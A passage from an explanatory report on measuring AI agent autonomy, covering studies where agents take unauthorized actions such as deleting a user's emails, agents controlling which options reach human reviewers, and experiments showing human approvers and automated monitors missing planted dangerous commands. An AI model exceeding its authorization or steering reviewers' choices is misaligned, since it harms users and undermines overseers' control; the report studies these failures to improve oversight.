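| The reviewer allowed a shell command | Autonomous, after automated review |
| The reviewer referred the command to the user, who said yes | Per-action approval |
| The reviewer blocked a command, and the user then allowed that exact command | Per-action approval |
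| The user's own narrow rule allowed the command before the reviewer saw it | Autonomous, under standing authorization |
| The software company's built-in list allowed it | Autonomous, by product default |

### Actions that nobody authorized

Some actions have no approval of any kind. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions, but in the process it archives several threads and deletes a few promotional emails. Nothing important is lost, but she had asked only for advice, and the agent's ability to delete emails didn't give it permission to do so.

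The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 real cases in which agents had gone beyond their instructions and built 286 test tasks from them. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the job, and one or more actions that the instruction doesn't authorize. They ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent), for a total of 6,864 runs.

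Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of the runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, and agents that finished the job took unauthorized actions about as often as those that didn't. More than a third of the unauthorized behaviour (36.6%) was in tasks where it caused no direct harm to safety or privacy, so a company that logs only harmful incidents would miss it.

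The 19.2% is a share of runs, not actions. It shouldn't be taken as the rate in ordinary use, because every task included a situation likely to lead an agent to exceed its authorization. The true rate on these tasks may be higher, because the test counts only the unauthorized actions on its list.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. This is a correlation, and agents may have chosen to ask on different kinds of tasks. The simulated user also refused every unauthorized action the agent proposed. Yan's participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreach they were asked about, so asking real people would probably prevent less.

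Those approvals also need a code. If a user says yes to a lounge pass that wasn't part of the request, the purchase has per-action approval and is no longer unauthorized. Zhang and colleagues' email agent didn't ask for approval, so its deletions were both autonomous and unauthorized.

Permission settings can't identify unauthorized actions, so the measurer has to compare each action with the instruction. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) concludes that agents on shared systems can routinely do more than anyone has delegated to them. In its experiments, whether agents overstepped depended on how the software presented the available actions, not on their permissions.

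Agent users report the problem too. The delegation failures in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) include 498 cases of agents going beyond the task and 276 of agents taking consequential steps without asking, but only 81 of agents asking when they didn't need to.

An unauthorized action should count as autonomous and also appear on a separate line. Suppose an audit of the lamp shop's 380 small refunds finds 19 that went to customers who had only asked when their lamp would arrive. All 19 were below $50, so the settings permitted them. If the shop removed them from the count as errors, its autonomous share would fall only from 95% to 94.8%, and no reader would notice the omission.

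The 19 may also be too low if the audit relied on a simple automatic check. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested whether agents stay within the boundaries of an assignment. A mechanical check missed 331 of the 558 violations, and a model found the missed ones by reading the full records. If the shop's check missed the same proportion, the true number would be about 47. The shop's refunds are very different from those tests, so a person should read a sample of the cases that the check passed.

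## How law decides whether a human was really involved

Lawmakers have had to separate human decisions from automated ones for almost fifty years. In 1978, France barred courts from basing decisions that assess a person's behaviour solely on automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The EU made this protection a general right in 1995 and carried it into Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. The UK and California have since written their own versions. Each amounts to an approval rule, because it has to determine when a person's part in a decision is too small to count.

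### "Solely automated" in the EU

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, divides Article 22 of the GDPR into three conditions. The article covers only decisions, only those that rest "solely" on automated processing, and only those that affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

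In guidelines of 2017, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a lender escape the rule by having an employee click "confirm". According to Rijo, they require meaningful human involvement, so decisions stay under Article 22 if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score. If an employee confirms 300 refusals without reading them, the guidelines treat all of them as automated, even though the log records them as human decisions.

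Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person gives explicit consent. These decisions are still solely automated, so a measurer should count them. A measurer should also count automated decisions that a human reviews only afterward, as with the appeals at Cigna.

Even a large case can reveal little about how many decisions were fully automated, as a dispute over Uber shows. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low between 2018 and 2022. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which received the original complaint, refers to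 a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, and told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

Uber also told Reuters that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one reason, and leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. It also counts drivers rather than suspensions, so a driver the software suspended three times would appear at most once. Rijo (2026) points out in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the Dutch authority hasn't published a driver count. The size of the fine doesn't indicate how many drivers were affected either, because the authority based it on Uber's turnover.

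### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

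The CJEU held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

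The judgment moves the unit of counting from the loan to the score. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank and an employee signs every answer. The agency gives 200 of them a low score, and the bank refuses 196 of those. If every signature counts as a human decision, the autonomous share is zero. If the scores are the decisions, at least the 200 low ones are automated, so the share is at least 20%. Whether the other 800 count depends on how strongly the bank also relied on good scores.

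The number of decisions can also depend on which step is counted. If three banks refuse the same person because of one score, there are three loan decisions but only one scoring decision.

The judges didn't set a percentage for "strongly". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that they relied on the referring court's description of what banks do. In the example, the bank followed 98% of the low scores, which fits "almost all", but it is unclear whether 70% would be enough.

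The judges in the SCHUFA case based their reasoning partly on the separation between the two companies involved. The lamp shop's agent and clerk work for the same business, so the judgment is less certain to apply if the agent rates the damage and the clerk pays whatever it recommends. The rule against token reviews would probably lead to the same result. The SCHUFA judgment fits better when one company's agent acts on an assessment bought from another company. It also weakens the UK Home Office's defence that its visa tool sorted applications rather than deciding them, although the tool's ratings may not have determined the outcome.

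### The UK's two tests

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can issue regulations that decide whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. New regulations could therefore change a UK count of solely automated decisions even if the software and staff stayed the same.

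The new law is also more permissive. Businesses may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the result, although stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. For recruitment, the regulator, the ICO, lets employers choose between involving a human meaningfully and applying the safeguards. Companies therefore have less reason than before to describe their reviewers as involved. If more UK employers report automated hiring in 2026 than in 2025, some may only have changed how they describe the same process.

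The ICO published its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation in March, and it is still a draft. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the draft expects a reviewer to have real authority, understand the software's output and be able to override it. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, adds that the reviewer needs training, and that designing or building a system doesn't count as meaningful involvement in its decisions. By that reasoning, writing the $50 rule didn't by itself involve the lamp shop's manager in the $40 refund, so the draft supports the head of customer service against the finance director.

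Earlier ICO advice put the burden of proof on the company. According to Data Protection Report (2019), if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may effectively be solely automated. Reviewers should also feel confident that nobody will penalize them for overriding the system. A regulator has good reason to treat decisions as automated when evidence of human review is missing, since otherwise a company would benefit from keeping poor records. Someone who wants to measure the share of automated decisions accurately should count such cases separately as "unknown".

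A similar difference arises when a company can't tell which of its decisions had a meaningful review. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the draft tells companies to apply the safeguards to all those decisions. Suppose a clerk properly considers 300 of 400 cases, but the log doesn't show which ones. All 400 people should get the safeguards, but only 25% of the decisions were autonomous.

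The same Act contains a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Until April, the lamp shop's clerk had that opportunity in the evening payment run, so under this test none of those refunds was entirely automated, even on evenings when the clerk didn't open the list. The test covers only whether a human could have changed the outcome, which is half of effective control. The "meaningful involvement" test is closer to a test of whether the human would have changed it.

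For the police, the Act defines a significant decision as one with an adverse effect. If software closed 900 cases in people's favour and acted against 100, only the 100 could count as significant decisions.

### California's conditions on the reviewer

California's rules were finished in September 2025, and the duties on automated decision-making begin in January 2027. They apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. The law firm Alston & Bird sets out the three things that human involvement requires of a person:

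- They know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
- They analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Alston & Bird was describing a 2025 draft, but the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the final rules were largely the same.

A reviewer can fail any one of these conditions. A new clerk at the lamp shop may have full authority over refunds but not know what the agent's "damage confidence 0.8" means. An experienced clerk may understand the score but need the manager's permission to disagree with it. California would treat both clerks' decisions as automated if the decisions were significant enough for its rules to apply.

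The California Privacy Protection Agency answered hundreds of objections to its draft rules in *FSOR Appendix B*. Some commenters wanted the rules to guarantee reviewers enough time and resources. The agency replied that analysing the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources. Another commenter proposed that reviewers should only have to be able to analyse outputs when appropriate, not review each result. The agency rejected that too, though it added that a reviewer needn't study *all* the information. An average review time of 1.2 seconds per claim, as in Cigna's spreadsheets, would be very hard to defend under this standard.

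### How a definition changes the count

California's first proposals were broader than its final definition. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human's decision. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications. Its software rejects 600 without human review, and recruiters carefully review the other 400, using the software's score as a key factor. The early definition covers all 1,000 decisions, while the final one covers only the 600 automatic rejections.

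The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that the rules affect 52,326 businesses, and its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* from August 2025 gives the same number. The estimate counts every business that the state's privacy law covers, and the package also includes cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. A business that no longer falls under the automated decision rules is still counted, so the estimate can't show how many businesses the narrower definition excluded.

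The estimated cost over ten years fell from about $12.5 billion in the 2024 estimate to $4.8 billion in the 2025 estimate. The 2024 estimate was $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1.0 billion a year afterwards. But the agency had also dropped other requirements, including some on behavioural advertising, so the narrower definition explains at most part of the difference.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces an employer's own discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet that definition. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to job applicants.

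The 18 employers with audits make up 4.6% of the 391, but that figure doesn't measure how many use automated hiring or how many obey the law. An employer without an audit may have broken the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its recruiters have enough discretion to put the tool outside the definition. Nobody can work out the real compliance rate from the employers' websites. It would be 45% if the law covered 40 of the 391 employers, but only 6% if it covered 300.

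Several commenters on California's rules also warned that companies would claim an exemption after "even glancing involvement" by a human. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that a business can't "self-certify out of coverage", because the exemption depends on whether its reviewers meet the conditions. That is a fair description of the law, but in practice each business will judge its own reviewers first, and the agency will have to investigate to find out whether the business was right.

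### Three refunds under each test

Three refund cases from the lamp shop show where the tests agree. In the first, a clerk opens an $80 claim, studies the photograph and the agent's recommendation, and approves the refund. In the second, the clerk looks only at names and amounts, then releases 50 refunds with one click, though the clerk could have unticked any of them. In the third, the agent pays $40 immediately under the manager's $50 rule. The table shows how many automated decisions would probably be counted under each test if refunds were significant enough for the law to apply.

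| Test | One refund approved alone | Batch of 50 | One refund under the standing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: a meaningful review, not a token one | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| EU: SCHUFA, if it applies within one company | 0 or 1, depending on how strongly the clerk relies on the agent | 50 | 1 |
| UK: meaningful human involvement | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| UK intelligence services: an opportunity to intervene | 0 | 0 | 1 |
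| California: knowledge, analysis and authority | 0 | 50 | 1 |

The refund under the standing rule counts as automated under all of the tests. None of them supports the finance director's position that the manager approved it in advance.

The other results depend on details that many logs leave out. If the clerk had seen only "Refund $80?" and clicked yes, the first refund would fail California's second condition. If the clerk had opened and studied ten of the 50 cases in the batch, the other 40 would still be automated decisions. If the $40 refund had waited in the evening payment run, it would no longer count as automated under the looser UK test.

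### Where the tests fit agents badly

These laws protect people from decisions about them, but most of what agents do isn't a decision about anyone. An agent that force-pushes over a colleague's code may do serious damage without deciding anyone's loan, job or housing. A $40 refund is probably too small to count under European law, and California's rules don't cover refunds. The lamp shop's agent could pay nearly every refund alone for a year, and the shop could still truthfully report no automated decisions in the legal sense.

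Conversely, an agent that sorts job applications may leave one unopened until the vacancy closes. The applicant loses the job just as if the agent had sent a rejection, and a court might well call that a decision, even though the log contains no tool call to count.

The tests also assume that the reviewer works for the organization that makes the decision, but when a shopping agent buys sneakers, the customer approves the purchase. A customer who signs an open mandate with a budget and a list of shops is closer to giving consent than to reviewing a decision, and under the GDPR, consent doesn't make a decision less automated.

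The number of actions is a more practical difficulty. California's conditions suit decisions that deserve several minutes of someone's time. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 agent actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval. If a person spent one minute analysing each action, the 720 would take 12 hours and all 10,000 would take about 167 hours.

Regulators haven't yet written a separate test for agents. The California Privacy Protection Agency refused to exempt them, and its rules apply whenever a business uses an agent to make a significant decision. The UK regulator, the ICO, asked in October for evidence on agents, with a deadline of 20 November (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Its report on advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), states that an organization can't transfer its responsibility by having an agent do the work, but this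 doesn't determine whether a human was involved in the agent's actions.

A measurer can still apply the legal conditions on the reviewer to any action, however small its effect on a person. Authority is the easiest to check, because the software's settings and the company's policies show who can refuse an action. Knowledge, analysis and time are harder to check, because they require evidence of what the reviewer understood and did before approving the action.

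## Testing whether an approval was a real decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A clerk who can refuse a refund but knows nothing about the lamp has formal authority but little real authority. Similarly, a country's president formally heads the executive branch but in practice controls only a few of its decisions.

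In their model, a subordinate looks into several possible projects and recommends one to a superior, who can always overrule the recommendation. The superior learns enough to judge the projects with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommended. An uninformed superior accepts the recommendation, because a blind choice of her own could be much worse and the subordinate's favourite is usually better for her than no project. Her expected payoff is:

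*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

*B* is the value of her preferred project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the value she gives up to become informed. The middle term is her expected gain from rubber-stamping, when she approves the subordinate's choice without knowing enough to judge it herself. Suppose the lamp shop's clerk knows enough to judge 10% of the refunds over $50, and the agent knows enough to judge 90%. The clerk's judgment then settles 10% of the cases, and the agent's settles 90% of the remaining 90%, or 81%. In the other 9%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The log shows a human approval for every refund paid, including those the agent's judgment settled.

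In Aghion and Tirole's model, rubber-stamping is the sensible choice for an uninformed superior, so it isn't necessarily a sign of laziness. They expect more of it when superiors have too many decisions to make or too little time. Some of the software practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied had given up reviewing for similar reasons, including time pressure, tiredness and too much information. Repeated approval may therefore reflect a need to get work done rather than growing trust in the agent.

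### Five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The time a reviewer spends is easy to log. A very short time can rule out a proper review, as with the 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna, but a long time can't show that one took place. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers, each using one of four screens, to approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set.

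| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

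The people who saw the chronological log took the longest, yet they approved more unsafe actions than those who saw the same facts arranged around the consequence. After adjustment, the second group's rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower, but this difference is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 higher). Review times clearly depend on the screen, so a measurer should compare them only between people who use the same one.

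Changes over time are more informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex. It also proposes tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. In the lamp shop, a log entry showing that the clerk opened the photograph would be better evidence of a real decision than ten seconds spent on the approval screen.

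A reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that an approval was a real decision. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent and recorded their gaze, pulse and clicks. Participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's steps raised users' confidence, especially when they were wrong.

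Edits are stronger evidence of a real decision than review time because the reviewer has to engage with the content to make them. But a clerk may correct a spelling mistake in the apology without noticing that the customer received the same refund last week, and a good agent's work may need no edits.

The refusal rate alone doesn't prove control, although it seems a more direct measure of it because a refusal changes the outcome. These three reviewers each handle 1,000 requests and approve 97% of them.

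| Reviewer | Bad requests | Bad requests stopped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies every request and judges it correctly | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Studies one request in ten and approves the rest | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 30 | About 1 | 3% |

The reviewer who studies one request in ten has the same approval rate as the perfect reviewer, but oversees a much worse agent and lets 270 bad actions through. A falling refusal rate is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may have stopped checking requests or the agent may have improved.

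A second person can check the reviewer's answers by judging the same requests independently. The percentage of matching answers is misleading when nearly everything gets approved, because two people who each approve 97% of requests at random will agree about 94% of the time. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

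Even careful reviewers may disagree about risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 agent actions in the roles of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of the actions safe, while the pragmatic one considered 87 safe. Agreement among all three, measured by kappa, was 0.52. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the simulated reviewers did. But if two attentive people can disagree this much, disagreement with a second reviewer doesn't prove that the first was careless.

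Planted errors give the strongest evidence because the measurer knows the right answer in advance, but the catch rate applies only to errors like those planted. In the experiment by Yan, people who had to approve every action refused to let the assistant announce their travels publicly in 79% of cases, but refused an unrequested phone call to the airport in only 12%. A measurer who planted only one of these errors would judge the same reviewers very differently depending on which one it was.

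### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared human approval with auto mode, its automated review for Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

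The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had blocked.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode still missed 11%. Adding a human check would have helped little, because the testers caught only six, or 5%, of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to recognize too.

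Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, which could explain some of the difference.

With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, so the set-up matters more. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. The unfamiliar code may also have made it harder to tell which commands belonged to the task, although the planted ones were meant to be obvious. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, which would make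 the 13.6% too high.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. The planted commands were the kind of action auto mode is built to block, so the 89% may not apply to subtler mistakes. The article also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic has some evidence from real work, where people had something to lose. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but a model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

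The 13.6% catch rate differs from the share of prompts that people read, because a tester may read a command and misjudge it, or refuse it without reading. Suppose that people who don't read refuse 3% of prompts at random, which is the refusal rate in ordinary use. Then 11% of the testers were reading if readers catch every dangerous command, and 23% were if readers catch half. On the same assumption, the 5% catch rate late in a session is close to the 3% that testers would have caught without reading.

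Human catch rates were much higher in the other experiments than in Anthropic's. Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach when they had to review every action. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants who saw only a short description stopped 45% of unsafe actions. The experiments differed in which bad actions were planted and how often they appeared. Half of the actions were bad in one study and seven of 18 in the other, while Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

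People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic visual search experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Reading a command differs from looking for a weapon in an X-ray, but a test in which half of the requests are bad will probably overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work, where bad requests are rarer.

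### How much a reviewer can review

Turan's study suggests that sending more actions to a human can make an agent less safe. The reviewers in this part were also simulated, with no people involved. Turan assumed that a reviewer who has already checked ℓ actions catches a dangerous one with probability

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half after 50 reviews, and 20% after 65 or more. When Turan sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the 64% that a model scored as riskiest reduced that to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review.

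Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue. A simulated reviewer who never tired would do best by checking everything. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts, as the simulation assumes, but they started at 17% rather than 100%. Yan found no sign that fewer prompts help in a short session. Participants who answered ten prompts blocked slightly less overreach than those who answered 18. Fatigue may appear only after more than 18 prompts.

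Any report of a catch rate should also state the reviewers' workload. A clerk who catches most planted errors at nine in the morning may catch few at the end of a shift, so testers should spread planted errors across the day in proportion to the number of real requests.

### Raising the recorded autonomy level

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that weak approvals should change how a bank classifies its agent. The working draft has five tiers of autonomy, T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees exactly which resource it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

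If the approval log of a supposed T2 agent shows "consistently reflexive acceptance", the bank would have to record the agent as T3, whatever the software's settings. The evidence could include review times, edits, refusals and how often reviewers catch harmless planted errors. This rule changes the label of the whole system, so it goes further than the legal tests, most of which assess whether a human was meaningfully involved in a particular decision.

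The draft doesn't say how low a catch rate has to be before an agent moves to T3, so two banks with the same evidence could choose different tiers. The rule would also be crude for calculating an autonomous share. If a test showed that the lamp shop's clerk catches 40% of planted errors, moving all 20 of March's individual approvals into the autonomous count would raise the share from 95% to 100%, as though the clerk caught nothing. It is better to keep the 95% and report the catch rate beside it.

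### A veto that nobody uses

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the US research organization RAND, models how people could gradually lose control over decisions. The model is based on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group that can settle an outcome if its members agree, and a *minimal* one loses that power if any member leaves. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

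Humans can lose influence in this model in three ways. An organization can remove people from its decisions, give AI systems a say of their own, or let AI choose which options reach the people who decide. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes this last route, agenda control, as the most subtle because people never learn about the options that the AI left out. Suppose the customer with the torn shade would accept a new one, but the lamp shop's agent offers the clerk only a choice between refunding $80 and refunding $60. The clerk makes a real decision between the two refunds, but the agent has already ruled out replacing the shade, which would have cost the least.

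The coalition measures don't show whether anyone uses a veto. A refund over $50 goes out only if the agent proposes it and the clerk approves it, so the two form the minimal coalition for paying, and either can block the payment alone. This is true whether the clerk studies every photograph or has clicked yes for three years without looking. Past outcomes don't settle the matter either, because a clerk who approved every proposal may have agreed with each one or never checked. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against a similar mistake, "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

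Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. This would flag the clerk who never refuses, but an unused veto can still have influence. Suppose the clerk refused every refund without a photograph in January, and the manager then told the agent to stop proposing them. Refusals might fall to zero in February because the clerk's earlier refusals had changed what the agent proposed. Aghion and Tirole similarly note in a footnote that even an uninformed superior can sometimes withhold approval until the subordinate provides information that rules out a harmful project.

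The shop can test whether the clerk's approvals are real decisions by planting a fictitious refund request that has no photograph. The veto still works if the clerk refuses the request, but it is only a formality if the clerk approves it.

Agenda control needs a separate test, because a clerk could catch every planted error and still never see the best option. A second reviewer can read the customer's message and write down a solution before seeing the agent's proposals. The measurer then counts how often that solution was missing from the clerk's options.

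### Auditing a sample of approvals

An audit needs both real requests and planted ones. The real requests show what reviewers normally see and do, but they usually include too few bad actions to measure a catch rate. If 3% of requests are bad, a random sample of 385 contains about 12 bad ones, and a catch rate based on 12 cases has a margin of error of up to 28 percentage points. The sample must also include requests the reviewer refused. In a sample of approvals alone, every bad action is one the reviewer missed, so the measured catch rate would always be zero.

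1. List all requests that went to a human during the period, and draw a random sample. Sample single approvals and batches separately.
2. For each one, record what the screen showed, how long the reviewer took, whether they opened the evidence, and what they changed or refused.
3. Give the full record to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer. Send disagreements to a third person.
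4. Write planted errors of several kinds, based on mistakes that the agent has made or could plausibly make. Include some that a reviewer can recognize only from earlier steps.
5. Tell reviewers that tests will take place, but not when. Name someone who knows about each test and can step in if a reviewer raises an alarm.
6. Change only the text of the prompt, as Anthropic did, and make the software block the planted action whatever the reviewer answers. Use fictitious customers and accounts.
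7. Show the reviewer the genuine request afterwards, since a yes to the planted text doesn't approve it. Remove the planted requests from the autonomous share.
8. Report the catch rate for each kind of error, along with the share of legitimate requests that reviewers approved.

Both rates are necessary because a reviewer could catch every error by refusing everything. Managers should not use the results to judge individual clerks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure. For example, a clerk who knows that managers rank staff by review time can leave each prompt open for 30 seconds before clicking yes.

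For a simple random sample, the number of cases needed for a 95% margin of error *m* is about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the expected rate. A measurer who has no idea what to expect should use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. The last column assumes that one request in every 100 is planted.

| Margin of error | Planted errors needed | Requests needed in total |
|---|---|---|
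| ±10 points | 97 | 9,700 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 38,500 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 106,800 |

Planting errors more often would give results sooner, but it might make reviewers more alert than usual. Real targets can be very rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts them at well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. A company also shouldn't count on planted errors to train its reviewers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases detected no more cancers than having two people check each image.

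The formula also assumes the results are independent, which isn't true when the same clerk answers several planted requests. Suppose 35 clerks receive 11 each, for a total of 385, and the correlation between results from the same clerk is 0.1. The sample then gives about as much information as 193 independent cases, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to 7. Anthropic avoided this problem by testing each person once.

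The lamp shop handles too few refunds for such a test. Its clerk reviews about 20 a month, so planting one error per 100 requests would mean one every five months, and planting 97 errors would take about 40 years. The manager can instead report the clerk's catch rate as unknown and have a second person re-examine all 20 refunds each month.

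## One month of agent activity counted in different ways

This section uses an invented log of one month at an online retailer much larger than the lamp shop. The retailer's agents did 1,000 tasks and took 10,000 actions that month.

| Workflow | Tasks | Actions per task | Total actions | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code fixes | 100 | 60 | 6,000 | A programmer approves each action |
| Reports | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | A manager signs off each report |
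| Refunds | 500 | 2 | 1,000 | A clerk approves them in batches of 50 |
| Email replies | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | A standing rule lets the agent answer alone |

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that each sign-off covers everything in its report, and that the clerk can see the facts of each refund and remove any refund from the batch. Real logs fit these assumptions less neatly. If only 7.2% of the actions in the code fixes had reached a person, as in OpenAI's illustration, programmers would have approved 432 actions instead of 6,000.

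People at the retailer made 6,211 decisions that month: 6,000 approvals of single actions, 200 sign-offs, ten batch approvals and one rule. Code fixes accounted for 97% of these decisions. Refunds made up half of the tasks but required only ten decisions.

### Four approval rules

Each row of the next table accepts one more form of approval than the row above it, so the autonomous share can only fall.

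| What counts as human approval | Autonomous actions | Autonomous tasks | Autonomous workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
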